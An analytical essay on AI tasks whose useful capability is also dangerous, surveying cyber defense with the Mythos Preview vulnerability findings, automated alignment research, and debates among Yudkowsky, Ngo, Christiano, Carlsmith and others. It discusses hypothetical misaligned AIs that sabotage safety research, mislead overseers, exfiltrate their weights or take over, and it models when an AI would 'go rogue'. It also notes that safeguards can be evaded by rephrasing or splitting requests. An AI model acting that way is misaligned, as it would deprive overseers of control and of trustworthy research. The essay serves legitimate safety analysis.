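# AI tasks in which the useful capability is also the dangerous one

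## Jobs that need a dangerous capability, and why early AI is wanted for them

Some of the jobs that people most want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to do can't be done well without abilities that could also cause great harm. These jobs are called dual-use tasks. Four of them recur in plans for the coming years: cyber defense, AI research, defense against disease, and strategic or political advice. People disagree about whether AI can help with these tasks safely, especially early on, before anyone can dependably control powerful systems.

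In cyber defense, an AI has to find the flaws in a program that an attacker would use. Security specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability, a working method of using it an exploit, and the fix that removes it a patch. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers patched the flaw, but a criminal who ran the same search first could have used it to crash machines. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that what makes such a model dangerous in the wrong hands also makes it valuable for repairing software. The company therefore kept the model from the general public and gave it to a group of large firms and more than 40 other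 organizations that look after critical software.

The other jobs also need capabilities that could do harm. In AI research, an AI that can design and run experiments on other AIs could help with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, but it could also help build stronger systems. In biodefense, people hope for faster vaccines, tests and disease surveillance, and some of that work draws on knowledge of how pathogens infect and spread. An AI strategic adviser that understands what will influence a voter or a foreign minister could also manipulate them.

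In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists all four among the ways AI labor could make the arrival of more powerful AI less dangerous. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers very similar areas in setting out the levels of ability at which the company thinks a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. Its areas are weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research together with misalignment. This overlap suggests that the useful tasks need dangerous capabilities, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because two tasks can belong to the same field without needing the same skill. For example, an AI might be excellent at reading vaccine trial data but useless to someone building a weapon.

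### How much the useful skill and the harmful one overlap

The overlap comes in at least three degrees, and the room for safeguards depends on which one a job involves.

Sometimes the same product is both useful and dangerous. A list of unpatched flaws in a program helps both its maintainers and attackers, regardless of who compiled the list. Whoever holds such a product can limit the harm by choosing who sees it and when. Anthropic, for example, withheld the details of unpatched flaws until a patch existed. In the meantime, it published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code that lets outsiders confirm later what the company knew.

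In other cases, the helpful and harmful jobs require different but overlapping skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit, and notes that an attacker needs to do both. A defender needs to find the vulnerability and then write a patch, so a developer could in principle offer help with finding and patching while withholding exploit development. This would be valuable because *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that what concerned Anthropic most in its internal tests was Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits and combine these into complete attacks. In practice, however, exploit development is hard to withhold because defenders also write exploits, to learn whether a vulnerability matters. Anthropic also expected its partners to use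 the model for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

The overlap is tightest when useful and harmful tasks require the same skill. An adviser who can predict how a rival government will react to an offer uses the same understanding of people that a manipulator uses. A developer cannot withhold the harmful part of such a skill without withholding the whole skill, so it can only control who uses the skill and what the AI tends to do with it.

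### Capability, disposition, misuse and misalignment

A capability is what an AI can do if it tries, or if someone makes it try. A disposition is what it tends to do with its capabilities, including what it refuses and what it pursues. A model can have a capability that it tends not to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so its users cannot get at everything the model can do. Some safeguards of this sort are dispositions, such as a trained tendency to refuse. Others are separate software, such as a filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs.

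An AI's capabilities can lead to harm mainly through misuse, in which people use them for bad ends, or misalignment, in which the AI pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whether the user or the AI has the bad intent. They add that real cases may involve both. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

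Reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. An AI that faithfully does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants to do terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think that in principle an approach to alignment need not. For dual-use tasks, showing that an AI is obedient is therefore not enough to show that it is safe.

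### How a general model gets its abilities

Models gain these abilities through training rather than from developers programming them one at a time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers begin with pre-training, in which a model trains on a very large and varied body of text, images or other data. When the model makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular job. In post-training, developers may train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The reward can come from human judgments or, in mathematics and coding, from checking whether the answer is correct. Post-training shapes the model's dispositions and also adds capability. Recent gains have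 come increasingly from this stage and from giving models more computing power while they work on an answer.

None of these steps gives a developer a simple way to produce a model that can patch software but can't break into it. Anthropic says Mythos Preview is strong at cybersecurity because of its general ability to understand and modify complex software. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) says the hacking skills arrived more or less incidentally as the company made the model smarter and better at coding. Removing an ability afterwards is also difficult. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that deleting a dangerous capability outright would be ideal, but that nobody had found a satisfactory technique and that the deletion might damage too many good uses.

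### Why people want early AI for these jobs

Early AI means, roughly, the first systems that can do these jobs about as well as leading human experts, before anyone knows how to make much stronger systems safe. The main reason not to wait for that knowledge is that people may need the AI's help to get it.

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed that instead of solving the whole alignment problem themselves, people build an AI just aligned enough to speed up alignment research, and then use it to align more capable systems. He compared this to a "minimum viable product", the business term for the simplest version of a product that is still worth having. Such an AI would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster than they do and try many ideas in parallel. People would still have to judge its proposals, but Leike thought that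 judging an idea is often easier than having one. The field was also short of researchers, and automation would let organizations turn computing power into research. In the online discussion of Leike's proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one reader rated getting good alignment research out of early AI systems as comparable in importance to doing the research directly.

Leike also saw the dual-use problem in the plan. Empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on work much like ordinary machine-learning research, so an AI that can do their work may be very close in design to one that speeds up AI progress in general. Leike answered that machine-learning research would probably be automated anyway once models were capable enough, in which case the plan would not change the overall pace. That answer depends on a forecast about what other developers will do.

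In 2023 OpenAI adopted a version of the plan. The AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that would build a trustworthy AI able to do alignment research at about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The team planned to do both within four years.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives a more exact argument for automating alignment research first. He defines the minimum viable product as AI labor that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. An aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could do that work, so building the product can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the product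 first and have its help with the rest, and even if they couldn't, they might still be able to build the product. This is a good argument about difficulty, but it does not show that people will recognize a safe AI researcher when they have one. Carlsmith treats that as a separate and serious problem, since an AI with hidden aims could sabotage the research or hold back its best work.

The case for urgency rests on two feedback loops. In what Carlsmith calls the AI capabilities feedback loop, access to increasingly capable AI drives further progress in AI capabilities. In the AI safety feedback loop, safe access to such AI improves people's ability to develop it safely, judge its risks, and hold back when necessary. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. If AI does the capabilities work while humans, who are slow and scarce, do the safety work, the humans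 will probably run out of time unless somebody slows the capabilities work down. Carlsmith expects AI's help with safety to come from many separate contributions, and doubts that it is useful to look for a single "pivotal act", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for one large action that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI.

Only one of these loops has the word "safe" in its definition. A developer can often use an AI of doubtful alignment to make the next model better, but using it to make the next model safe requires some reason to trust its work. Leahy and colleagues made this complaint in 2024, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, saying that the strategy has an "ordering error" because people would need to achieve alignment before they could safely use AI to achieve it.

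### The argument against relying on early AI

The complaint extends from alignment research to the other dual-use tasks, and it is easier to test as a set of premises:

1. The job needs some capability, C, at a high level.
2. A system that has C at that level can cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or if it is misaligned.
3. No safeguard will be reliable by the time people need the job done.

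It follows that relying on early AI for the job means running the hazard before anyone can contain it.

Premise 1 is more plausible for some jobs than for others, and C may be broader than the job's name suggests. Alignment research, for example, might require AIs to think hard about human psychology, game theory and computer security. Carlsmith agrees that, other things being equal, this worry favors using AI on narrower sciences. But he replies that any leading model trained on internet text will already have been exposed to these subjects, so the extra risk seems worth taking.

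The second premise, about what a system could do, sets a high bar, since many harmful acts fall well short of catastrophe. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. This is evidence of a hazardous skill, but it does not establish how much real-world damage that skill could do. A misaligned AI could also corrupt the work itself, which adds a danger particular to each job. In one scenario in Anthropic's risk assessment, a model inside an organization alters the results of AI safety research.

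Premise 3 depends heavily on what "reliable" means. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards are improving, but users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. That standard may be more than enough against petty crime but too low where a single failure could be catastrophic.

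Even if all three premises hold and the job is hazardous, whether people should leave it undone depends on the alternatives. If other developers are using AI to build stronger AI, refusing its help with safety gives up that help and leaves most of the hazard in place.

The three main replies address different parts of the argument. Supporters of specialized models, meaning AIs trained for one field or kind of task, accept that the job needs C but deny that C must come in a general system. They would supply it without the ability to plan and act across many fields, which makes a general agent hard to contain. Others would give C to defenders first. They deny that C stays catastrophic once defenses are up, since an exploit is of little use against patched software. Those who reply from dispositions reject premise 3. They hold that an AI can have C and be safe to employ if developers can give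 it the right dispositions in time.

These replies address different hazards. A narrow model for designing proteins is unlikely to pursue goals of its own, but someone could still use it to do harm. Giving defenders early access mainly addresses misuse, and it can make misalignment more pressing because it puts the AI to work inside the most important systems. Good dispositions could in principle address misalignment, and much misuse as well if they include refusing malicious users. But this works only if developers can tell whether an AI really has those dispositions.

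## The view that no AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to help

The argument against relying on early AI is strongest if the level of ability that makes an AI useful also makes it dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this is true of the job they care about most, preventing AI from wiping out humanity. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on alignment long before the current models existed. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), published on MIRI's website, is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and act in about as many fields as humans can. Points 5 to 9 concern AI that is supposed to help.

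Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But developers have no such textbook, and they get no second try once a system is able to kill everyone. His standard for success is low: he would accept an AGI that did the decisive job with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

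### From the sponge to the nuclear core

Point 5 describes what Yudkowsky calls the safe-but-useless tradeoff. A weak AI may be harmless, but it doesn't stop someone else from building a stronger one. When people suggest using AI only for a task that seems safe, he usually answers that this would not prevent another developer from destroying the world six months later. Sometimes he answers that the task takes more powerful thinking than it seems to.

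According to point 6, an aligned AI therefore has to perform a pivotal act, one large action that stops all rivals. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He does not recommend this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. In a 2021 written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who took the more hopeful side, Yudkowsky imagined doing it with self-replicating, molecule-sized machines. He said he had an easier act in mind that was also far from politically acceptable, but he did not name it.

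Point 7 denies that a weak AI could perform any such act. A "pivotal weak use" would have to meet three conditions:

- The AI is passively safe, meaning too weak to do great harm whatever its aims.
- The act is strong enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world.
- People can't simply do it now, without the AI.

Yudkowsky says nobody has named a way for a weak AI to stop every rival developer because none exists. Stopping them all takes a lot of power, and the rivals are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. Those people would need an AI that finds strategies they were nowhere near finding themselves, and he thinks such an AI is no longer weak.

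According to point 8, developers also can't keep only the AI's useful abilities. Training tends to find general methods because they are the easiest to find and work best. An AI that learns to drive red cars has learned to drive, so it can drive blue cars too. In the debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky allowed that developers might get an AI that can drive blue cars but refuses to.

Mythos Preview's incidental skill at hacking supports a limited version of this view. But coding and hacking rely on the same understanding of software, and skill may not spread so easily between distant fields. AlphaFold 2, for example, is an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins very well but has no skill at deceiving people. Yudkowsky said in the debate that he could not have predicted that a system with so little general intelligence would be able to do this.

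In point 9 he compares a pivotal AI to the core of a nuclear reactor, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. The AI would have to run while capable of killing everybody, and only its design would prevent it from doing so. The makers of a weak AI can find and fix a mistake in its design, but the first serious mistake in a pivotal AI could kill everybody before anyone could correct it.

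### The fields that alignment research has to enter

In the debate, Ngo proposed alignment research itself as a pivotal act. Yudkowsky replied that it would be more dangerous than designing molecular machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. An AI that is expert in writing AI code could build a more capable successor, and one that understands its overseers well could mislead them. Game theory and computer security are on the list for similar reasons. A researcher who studies when an AI would pretend to cooperate, or how it might break out of its computer, also learns how to do those things. Carlsmith replies that models are already exposed to these fields through their training text, but that exposure is far short of solving new problems in them.

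Yudkowsky expected that any first workable plan would consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about such topics, whereas using it for alignment research means having it think about them.

He and Soares return to the idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where chapter 11, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, discusses the plan of Leike's former team at OpenAI. The book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, argues that solving alignment probably requires a far better understanding of intelligence, and that human scientists have made only a little progress on this in seventy years. It adds that an AI able to supply that understanding would be smart enough to be dangerous, strategic and deceptive.

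The supplement adds that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one, or an honest proposal from a trap. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues raise a related worry that errors could go undetected even when the AIs are not trying to sabotage anything. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that catching a bad proposal does not produce a good one. Developers who keep asking for new plans may end up with a flawed plan that is too complicated for them to find the flaw.

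An AI that worked only on biology would avoid most of these fields. This matters to Yudkowsky because he hopes people can enhance human intelligence, and that the enhanced humans could then solve alignment. But his reasoning counts against using a powerful AI even for this. He and Ngo discussed a close parallel, an AI that is superhuman at designing molecular machines but not at understanding and manipulating people. Yudkowsky said such an AI might be possible, but that developers would not get it by default and that he did not know how to build it. Enhancing human intelligence is also an unsolved scientific problem, so it may require the same general ability to do new research. Biology is also dangerous in itself. In *AGI Ruin*, his example of how a hostile AI could kill everyone begins with the AI ordering proteins from a commercial laboratory.

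This argument is a reason to distrust a biology AI powerful enough to solve the whole problem. It applies much less to a tool that predicts protein shapes and leaves the rest of the research to biologists.

### Why hard science might require a planner

These points rest on Yudkowsky's claim that to solve a hard problem, a system has to search through possible actions for ones that lead to the result it wants. He argues that a strong enough search is dangerous whatever machinery performs it, because it can find ways around human obstacles as well as technical ones.

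Barnett and Gillen (2024) set out this claim more fully in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*. They wrote it at MIRI but speak only for themselves. They are concerned with "hard tasks" on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Only a tiny share of the possible approaches to such a task succeed, and the obstacles are new and unlike one another. People can specify the task only by its outcome, because nobody yet knows the steps. Barnett and Gillen count alignment research as a hard task because they expect it to need new mathematics, large experiments and complicated engineering.

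Their argument then goes as follows:

1. An AI can't have memorized a response to every obstacle, because there are too many and nobody can foresee them all.
2. It takes less computing to keep the desired outcome in view and work out a response when an obstacle appears. This also works better on obstacles of a new kind.
3. An AI that has overcome a hundred varied obstacles on the way to a goal will probably overcome another of similar difficulty.
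4. Its behavior is therefore well described as choosing actions in order to reach an outcome. Barnett and Gillen call this approximate consequentialism.

They give a formal definition that uses mutual information (MI), a measure of how much learning one thing tells an observer about another. Let *a* be the AI's early actions, *s* the later state of the world, and *g* whether the AI achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

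MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

where ε is a very small number. In words, once an observer knows how the world turned out, knowing what the AI did adds almost nothing about whether it succeeded. "Cure this patient's cancer" is a goal of this kind. "Always act kindly" is instead a constraint on how the AI acts. For a constraint *c*, with *s*₀ standing for the state of the world while the AI is acting, the condition is

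MI(*s*; *c* | *a*, *s*₀) ≤ ε

Here, if an observer already knows what the AI did and in what circumstances, they learn almost nothing more from the outcome about whether it obeyed the constraint.

Real AIs would have goals of both kinds. Barnett and Gillen worry about an AI that pursues an outcome its makers didn't intend and lacks the constraints they wanted. They expect simple constraints to fail, because an AI that searches creatively for ways to reach its goal will tend to find loopholes. For example, an AI that isn't allowed to state falsehoods can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell them.

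Hard science also requires an AI to learn things that nobody knew when its training ended. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling for difficult calculations. It would be safer for a human to decide what the AI learns next, but the human would have to understand the problem well, and the research would not go much faster than human research. If the human just approves whatever the AI asks to learn, the AI is in effect directing itself. Its abilities then change as it works, so earlier tests become a poorer guide to what it will do.

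This is a plausible account of what a fully automated Manhattan Project would need, but it covers less of the help that people might want. Barnett and Gillen accept that an AI can write relatively simple code and be safe. Their argument is about AIs that speed up alignment research thirtyfold, which would mean doing about 97% of the work and leaving humans a thirtieth. An AI that doubled the pace would leave humans half the work, which could include many of the decisions that seem to require long-range planning. Barnett and Gillen also treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. And an AI that pursues outcomes is dangerous only if they are the wrong outcomes. They argue separately that the outcomes would be wrong, because current training sets an AI's goals very imprecisely.

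### Ngo's replies

Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looks very hard, but he thought AIs might be doing most of the work before people had to face that problem. He began by distinguishing between solving intellectual problems and achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever its makers call the task. He saw the danger in problems that lead a powerful mind into subjects where harmful strategies are easy to find once it understands them.

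Ngo then separated understanding from agency, which he roughly defined as having large-scale motives and being able to pursue them over long periods. He thought an AI could understand the world much better than humans do and still have little agency. Humans evolved to have a lot of agency because their ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete for power, and each generation had to relearn almost everything. Developers can train AIs on mathematics and science instead. Ngo's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but lost coherence over longer stretches.

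Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 had only memorized a huge number of shallow patterns, and doubted that just making such models larger would lead to AGI. He broadly agreed that it is easier to build an AI as good at science as Einstein than one equally good at taking over the world. But he thought that people who do not see what the two skills have in common would overestimate how good at science they can make an AI without also making it good at taking over the world.

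Yudkowsky and Ngo came closest to agreement on mathematics. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that developers could build an AI that was superhuman at proving theorems without being agentic. He said he would turn to that research immediately if a machine-checkable proof could save the world. He thought science was more dangerous, since a scientist must form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to test them. Ngo answered that these abilities come in degrees, and that someone analyzing data from a particle collider needs much less ability to affect the world than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that only studied data it had no part in producing might be less dangerous, but objected that no pivotal act uses only that ability.

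Yudkowsky concedes that some very capable AIs could be fairly safe, so his case rests mainly on the claim that none of them could do enough good.

Ngo also imagined an AI that writes plans for hypothetical situations without carrying them out or pursuing goals of its own. Yudkowsky thought this would be somewhat safer, but that anyone could make it dangerous by describing the actual world to it as the hypothetical situation. Ngo asked whether training could get an AI to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing molecular machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. His answer is convincing for an AI that powerful, but Ngo was asking about systems only somewhat beyond human ability.

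In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how good AIs would get at scientific research before anyone built AGI. Ngo expected them to surpass people of very low intelligence at it. He argued that such people still have general intelligence, so it would be surprising if narrow AI's research ability reached its limit in the small gap between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that the limit would be below those people's level.

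AI models are now far better at science than that. So either training can take models much further without general intelligence than Yudkowsky suspected, or the models already have a good deal of general intelligence and people have used them without a catastrophe. Either possibility supports Ngo's view of how much help is available early, though neither shows that an AI able to solve alignment would be safe. Soares, who moderated, thought the two disagreed about how useful "shallow" AI would get before dangerous things happened, and it has already become very useful.

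### Help without one decisive act

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts much of *AGI Ruin*, including that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls the notion of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AIs could reduce the risk in several ways, none of which has to be decisive. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

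Christiano also expects developers to take on large technical projects by training AIs on small tasks with quick feedback and then combining them in big collaborations, which would involve many humans at first. The AIs could suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes well before they could double the pace of AI research. Like Leike, he thinks checking such work is usually much easier than producing it. He also doubts that an AI good enough to do the research would have to be just as good at manipulation. Developers would be training it mainly for research, and humans are poorly adapted to research, so AIs may surpass them more easily at research than at manipulation.

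Yudkowsky had already answered proposals of this kind. *AGI Ruin* considers using GPT-4 to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments, and dismisses the idea because it would not stop the next developer. In his debate with Ngo, he expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AI that could destroy the world if somebody ran it with more computing power. He thought that in the best case, only a few developers would have AGI for the first three months to two years, before too many others had it. On this view, AI can give modest help, but there is too little time for that help to accumulate.

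Whether he is right depends on how fast the protective work accumulates compared with the danger. Even if no single weak act is enough, a hundred together might be. For instance, better alignment methods might become cheap enough for every developer to use, while clearer evidence of danger might lead governments to restrain developers who refused to use them. Christiano thinks ordinary policy influence of this sort probably won't succeed fully, but he gives it a much better chance than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. He adds that governments would rightly see a company able to burn all GPUs as a threat to their existence.

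Gradual help still has to reach the least careful developer, though, and there may be little time. Christiano himself thinks AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, possibly months. He also says that AI's help does not eliminate the alignment problem. If attack is much easier than defense, even many aligned AIs might not be able to protect people from a few unaligned ones.

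### Does the lack of an example show that no weak pivotal act exists?

If nobody has named a weak pivotal act, that is some evidence that there isn't one. The strength of that evidence depends on how well people have looked. Yudkowsky says they have looked, but he also says that every act he knows to be strong enough is politically unacceptable. He hasn't disclosed his best candidate, so other people can't check how much power it would take.

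He also has an argument that does not depend on the search. If an act required no superhuman intelligence, he says, people could do it now. This does not follow, because people leave undone many things that are within human ability but take too much skilled labor. An expert could have found the OpenBSD flaw long before Mythos Preview did. Christiano expects AIs to transform the world through their speed and low cost well before they need to understand most of it better than humans do. So an AI could make new things possible without having any thought that a human expert couldn't.

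That removes one reason to think weak pivotal acts can't exist, but it isn't an example of one, because finding software flaws does not stop anyone from building an AGI. An example would have to show how a million tireless experts could stop rival developers who may have a million of their own.

Ngo suggested that AI could help monitor AGI projects so well that the United States and China could work on a joint project without each fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. He also suggested that it could provide arguments, demonstrations or proofs strong enough to scare world leaders into slowing progress. Yudkowsky answered that countries would not agree to effective monitoring, and that whatever they did agree to would fail once the know-how had spread. His doubt about monitoring is a judgment about politics rather than about AI. He counted sufficiently compelling arguments as superhuman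 manipulation, which he thought was about the worst thing to try to align. That seems too hasty a judgment of demonstrations and proofs, which persuade people by giving them something they can check.

### Why its holders want a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should rely on AI to solve alignment, and that governments should halt the development of more capable AI everywhere. *AGI Ruin* argues that if only the leading developers held back, others would reach the same point later as chips and algorithms improved. Restraint would only delay the deadline unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Yudkowsky hopes people would use the time gained by a halt to enhance human intelligence.

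A worldwide halt would need much of the monitoring that he told Ngo was politically infeasible. He can still call for one, since a person may think a policy is unlikely but still the best chance available. But if governments can enforce a halt, dangerous AI can be stopped without superhuman intelligence, and AI of modest ability might help with the inspections. If they can't, refusing AI's help will not stop the developers who carry on anyway.

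## The view that danger depends on what the AI is disposed to do

Employers often hire people with dangerous skills. A virologist may know how to grow a lethal virus, and a bank's security engineer could probably break into the bank. Teaching them less would make them safer but unable to do their jobs. They are safe to employ because of how they choose to use their skills, and because colleagues, locks and laws make the worst choices hard to carry out. Some of those who disagree with Yudkowsky think an AI could be safe to employ in the same way, even if it could do enormous harm.

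Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars does not rule out this view, because it is about what an AI can do rather than what it chooses to do. In his comparison with a nuclear reactor in *AGI Ruin*, he allows that a good enough design could keep a dangerous AI safe, but he doubts that anyone can produce one in time.

### Motivations and options

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to stop an AI from "going rogue", which means seeking power in ways that people did not intend. Motivation control shapes what the AI wants. Option control shapes what its situation allows it to do, for instance by limiting its access to computers or making it likely to be caught. He thinks that people who write about alignment concentrate too much on two extremes: an AI that people could trust with unlimited power, and safeguards that would hold against the worst possible motives. People don't demand either of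 these from one another, but they teach children that crime is wrong and also make crime difficult.

His example is an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She believes she has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false identity. Four things affect her decision:

- Satisfaction: how content she is to go on doing her job.
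- Ambition: how much she wants $10 million under those conditions.
- Inhibition: how much she minds the lying and stealing involved.
- Failure aversion: how much she wants to avoid trying and failing.

Carlsmith's framework can be put as a rough formula. If *p* is the chance of success, going rogue is the better choice for her when

*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction

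Option control can lower *p*, while motivation control changes the other quantities. A fairly honest employee who uses a fairly secure payment system may never steal, even if neither her honesty nor the system's security would have been enough alone.

The formula also shows when this mixture stops working. A superintelligence that could take over easily would have a *p* close to 1, so failure aversion would hardly matter. If it also had many routes to power, it could probably find one that its inhibitions didn't cover, and slight ambition might then be enough to motivate a takeover attempt. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes an AI in roughly this position. The first AIs able to do expert research may have far fewer ways to take over, so the comparison with human employees suits them better.

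### How exact the AI's motives have to be

Yudkowsky and Soares's book predicts that training will leave AIs with strange drives that just happen to produce good behavior in training. Carlsmith reviewed the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, shortly before starting a job at Anthropic. He thinks the book may be right that the drives will be strange, and he accepts that an AI that remade the world according to slightly wrong values could leave nothing worth having. But he argues that developers only need an AI that follows instructions and turns down chances to take power, much as an honest person turns down a chance to lie without working out what the lie would achieve. They don't need to be able to trust it to remake the world.

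Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. This AI would be as safe as an honest one if the two concepts also agreed in the dangerous situations it actually met. He compares it to a program that recognizes pictures of cats, which can be reliable on new pictures even though certain altered images fool it that wouldn't fool a person. Recognizing a cat doesn't require as perfect a concept of cats as making the most catlike image possible, and Carlsmith thinks that refusing to seize power is more like recognizing.

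Yudkowsky doubts this mainly because he expects capabilities to generalize further than alignment. According to *AGI Ruin*, training corrects an AI's mistaken beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing corrects a mistaken goal that produces the right behavior in every test. Evolution, for example, selected humans very strictly for passing on their genes, but the intelligence that eventually got people to the Moon also let them invent contraception. Soares calls the point at which an AI's abilities become general and its alignment fails to keep up the "sharp left turn".

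Carlsmith answers that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not build their motives around it, whereas models learn early on from human text what honesty and harmlessness are. A model can know what honesty is without caring about it, but it is more likely to come to care about a concept it already has. He adds that models often behave well in situations unlike their training, and that people who count the lapses as evidence should count the good behavior too. These points weaken the comparison with evolution considerably, but they do not show that good behavior would last if the AI had a goal that strongly favored behaving badly.

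Carlsmith acknowledges that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as a company's growth over five years, and that power helps with almost any such result. The AI might then find loopholes in its constraints, as Barnett and Gillen warned. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Developers could forbid certain acts absolutely, but he thinks this would probably make the AI too cautious to be useful. The prohibition has to be strong enough to outweigh the advantages of gaining power while still letting the AI do useful work.

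### Whether a dangerous AI could do the research

Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to solve alignment would be dangerous. Carlsmith argues nearly the converse, that an AI able to cause a loss of control could probably also match top human experts at alignment research. He points out that an AI that took over would probably have to solve the alignment problem eventually, since it would want any stronger AIs it built to share its aims. So for at least some time before a loss of control, someone would probably have an AI capable of the alignment research people needed.

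Both claims could be true, in which case the useful and dangerous abilities arrive at about the same time and the question is whether people can get the AI to do the research safely. Carlsmith calls this eliciting the capability. An AI secretly seeking power might sabotage the research, but elicitation can also fail when the AI has no such plans. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to judge what the AI produces. Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He would have AIs do a great deal of it, partly to find better ways of checking research that can't be tested or proved.

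His inference is plausible but not certain. An AI that was excellent at hacking and persuasion might do enormous damage while being a mediocre alignment researcher. It would need to solve alignment eventually, but it might not be able to yet. The time between building such an AI and losing control of it might also be too short for much research.

Carlsmith adds that developers could keep a model ignorant of the dangerous fields involved in alignment research only by abandoning the usual method of training on internet text. They could instead use AI only on biology, to make humans more intelligent, but they would probably have to hold back AI progress for a long time, and the enhanced humans, unlike AIs, could not be copied or sped up.

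Even if working in these fields teaches an AI far more than reading about them, how much danger this adds depends on what the AI is disposed to do. Expertise in deception, for example, makes an AI much more dangerous if it is willing to deceive people, but otherwise adds little danger.

### Clymer's reply to the book

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer also replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. Clymer thinks an AI takeover is plausible but that their book does not justify near certainty. He takes its main argument to be that nobody can predict what an AI will do once it is much more powerful and much freer to act than it was in training.

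He describes two ways things could go well. In one, developers train AIs on narrow tasks under close supervision, and the AIs go on following instructions even when they are free to do otherwise. He finds this plausible because models that learn to follow instructions in one area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in other languages and in programming. Developers could then run 10,000 copies of a trustworthy AI researcher at ten times human speed, which would produce 100,000 years of one person's work every year.

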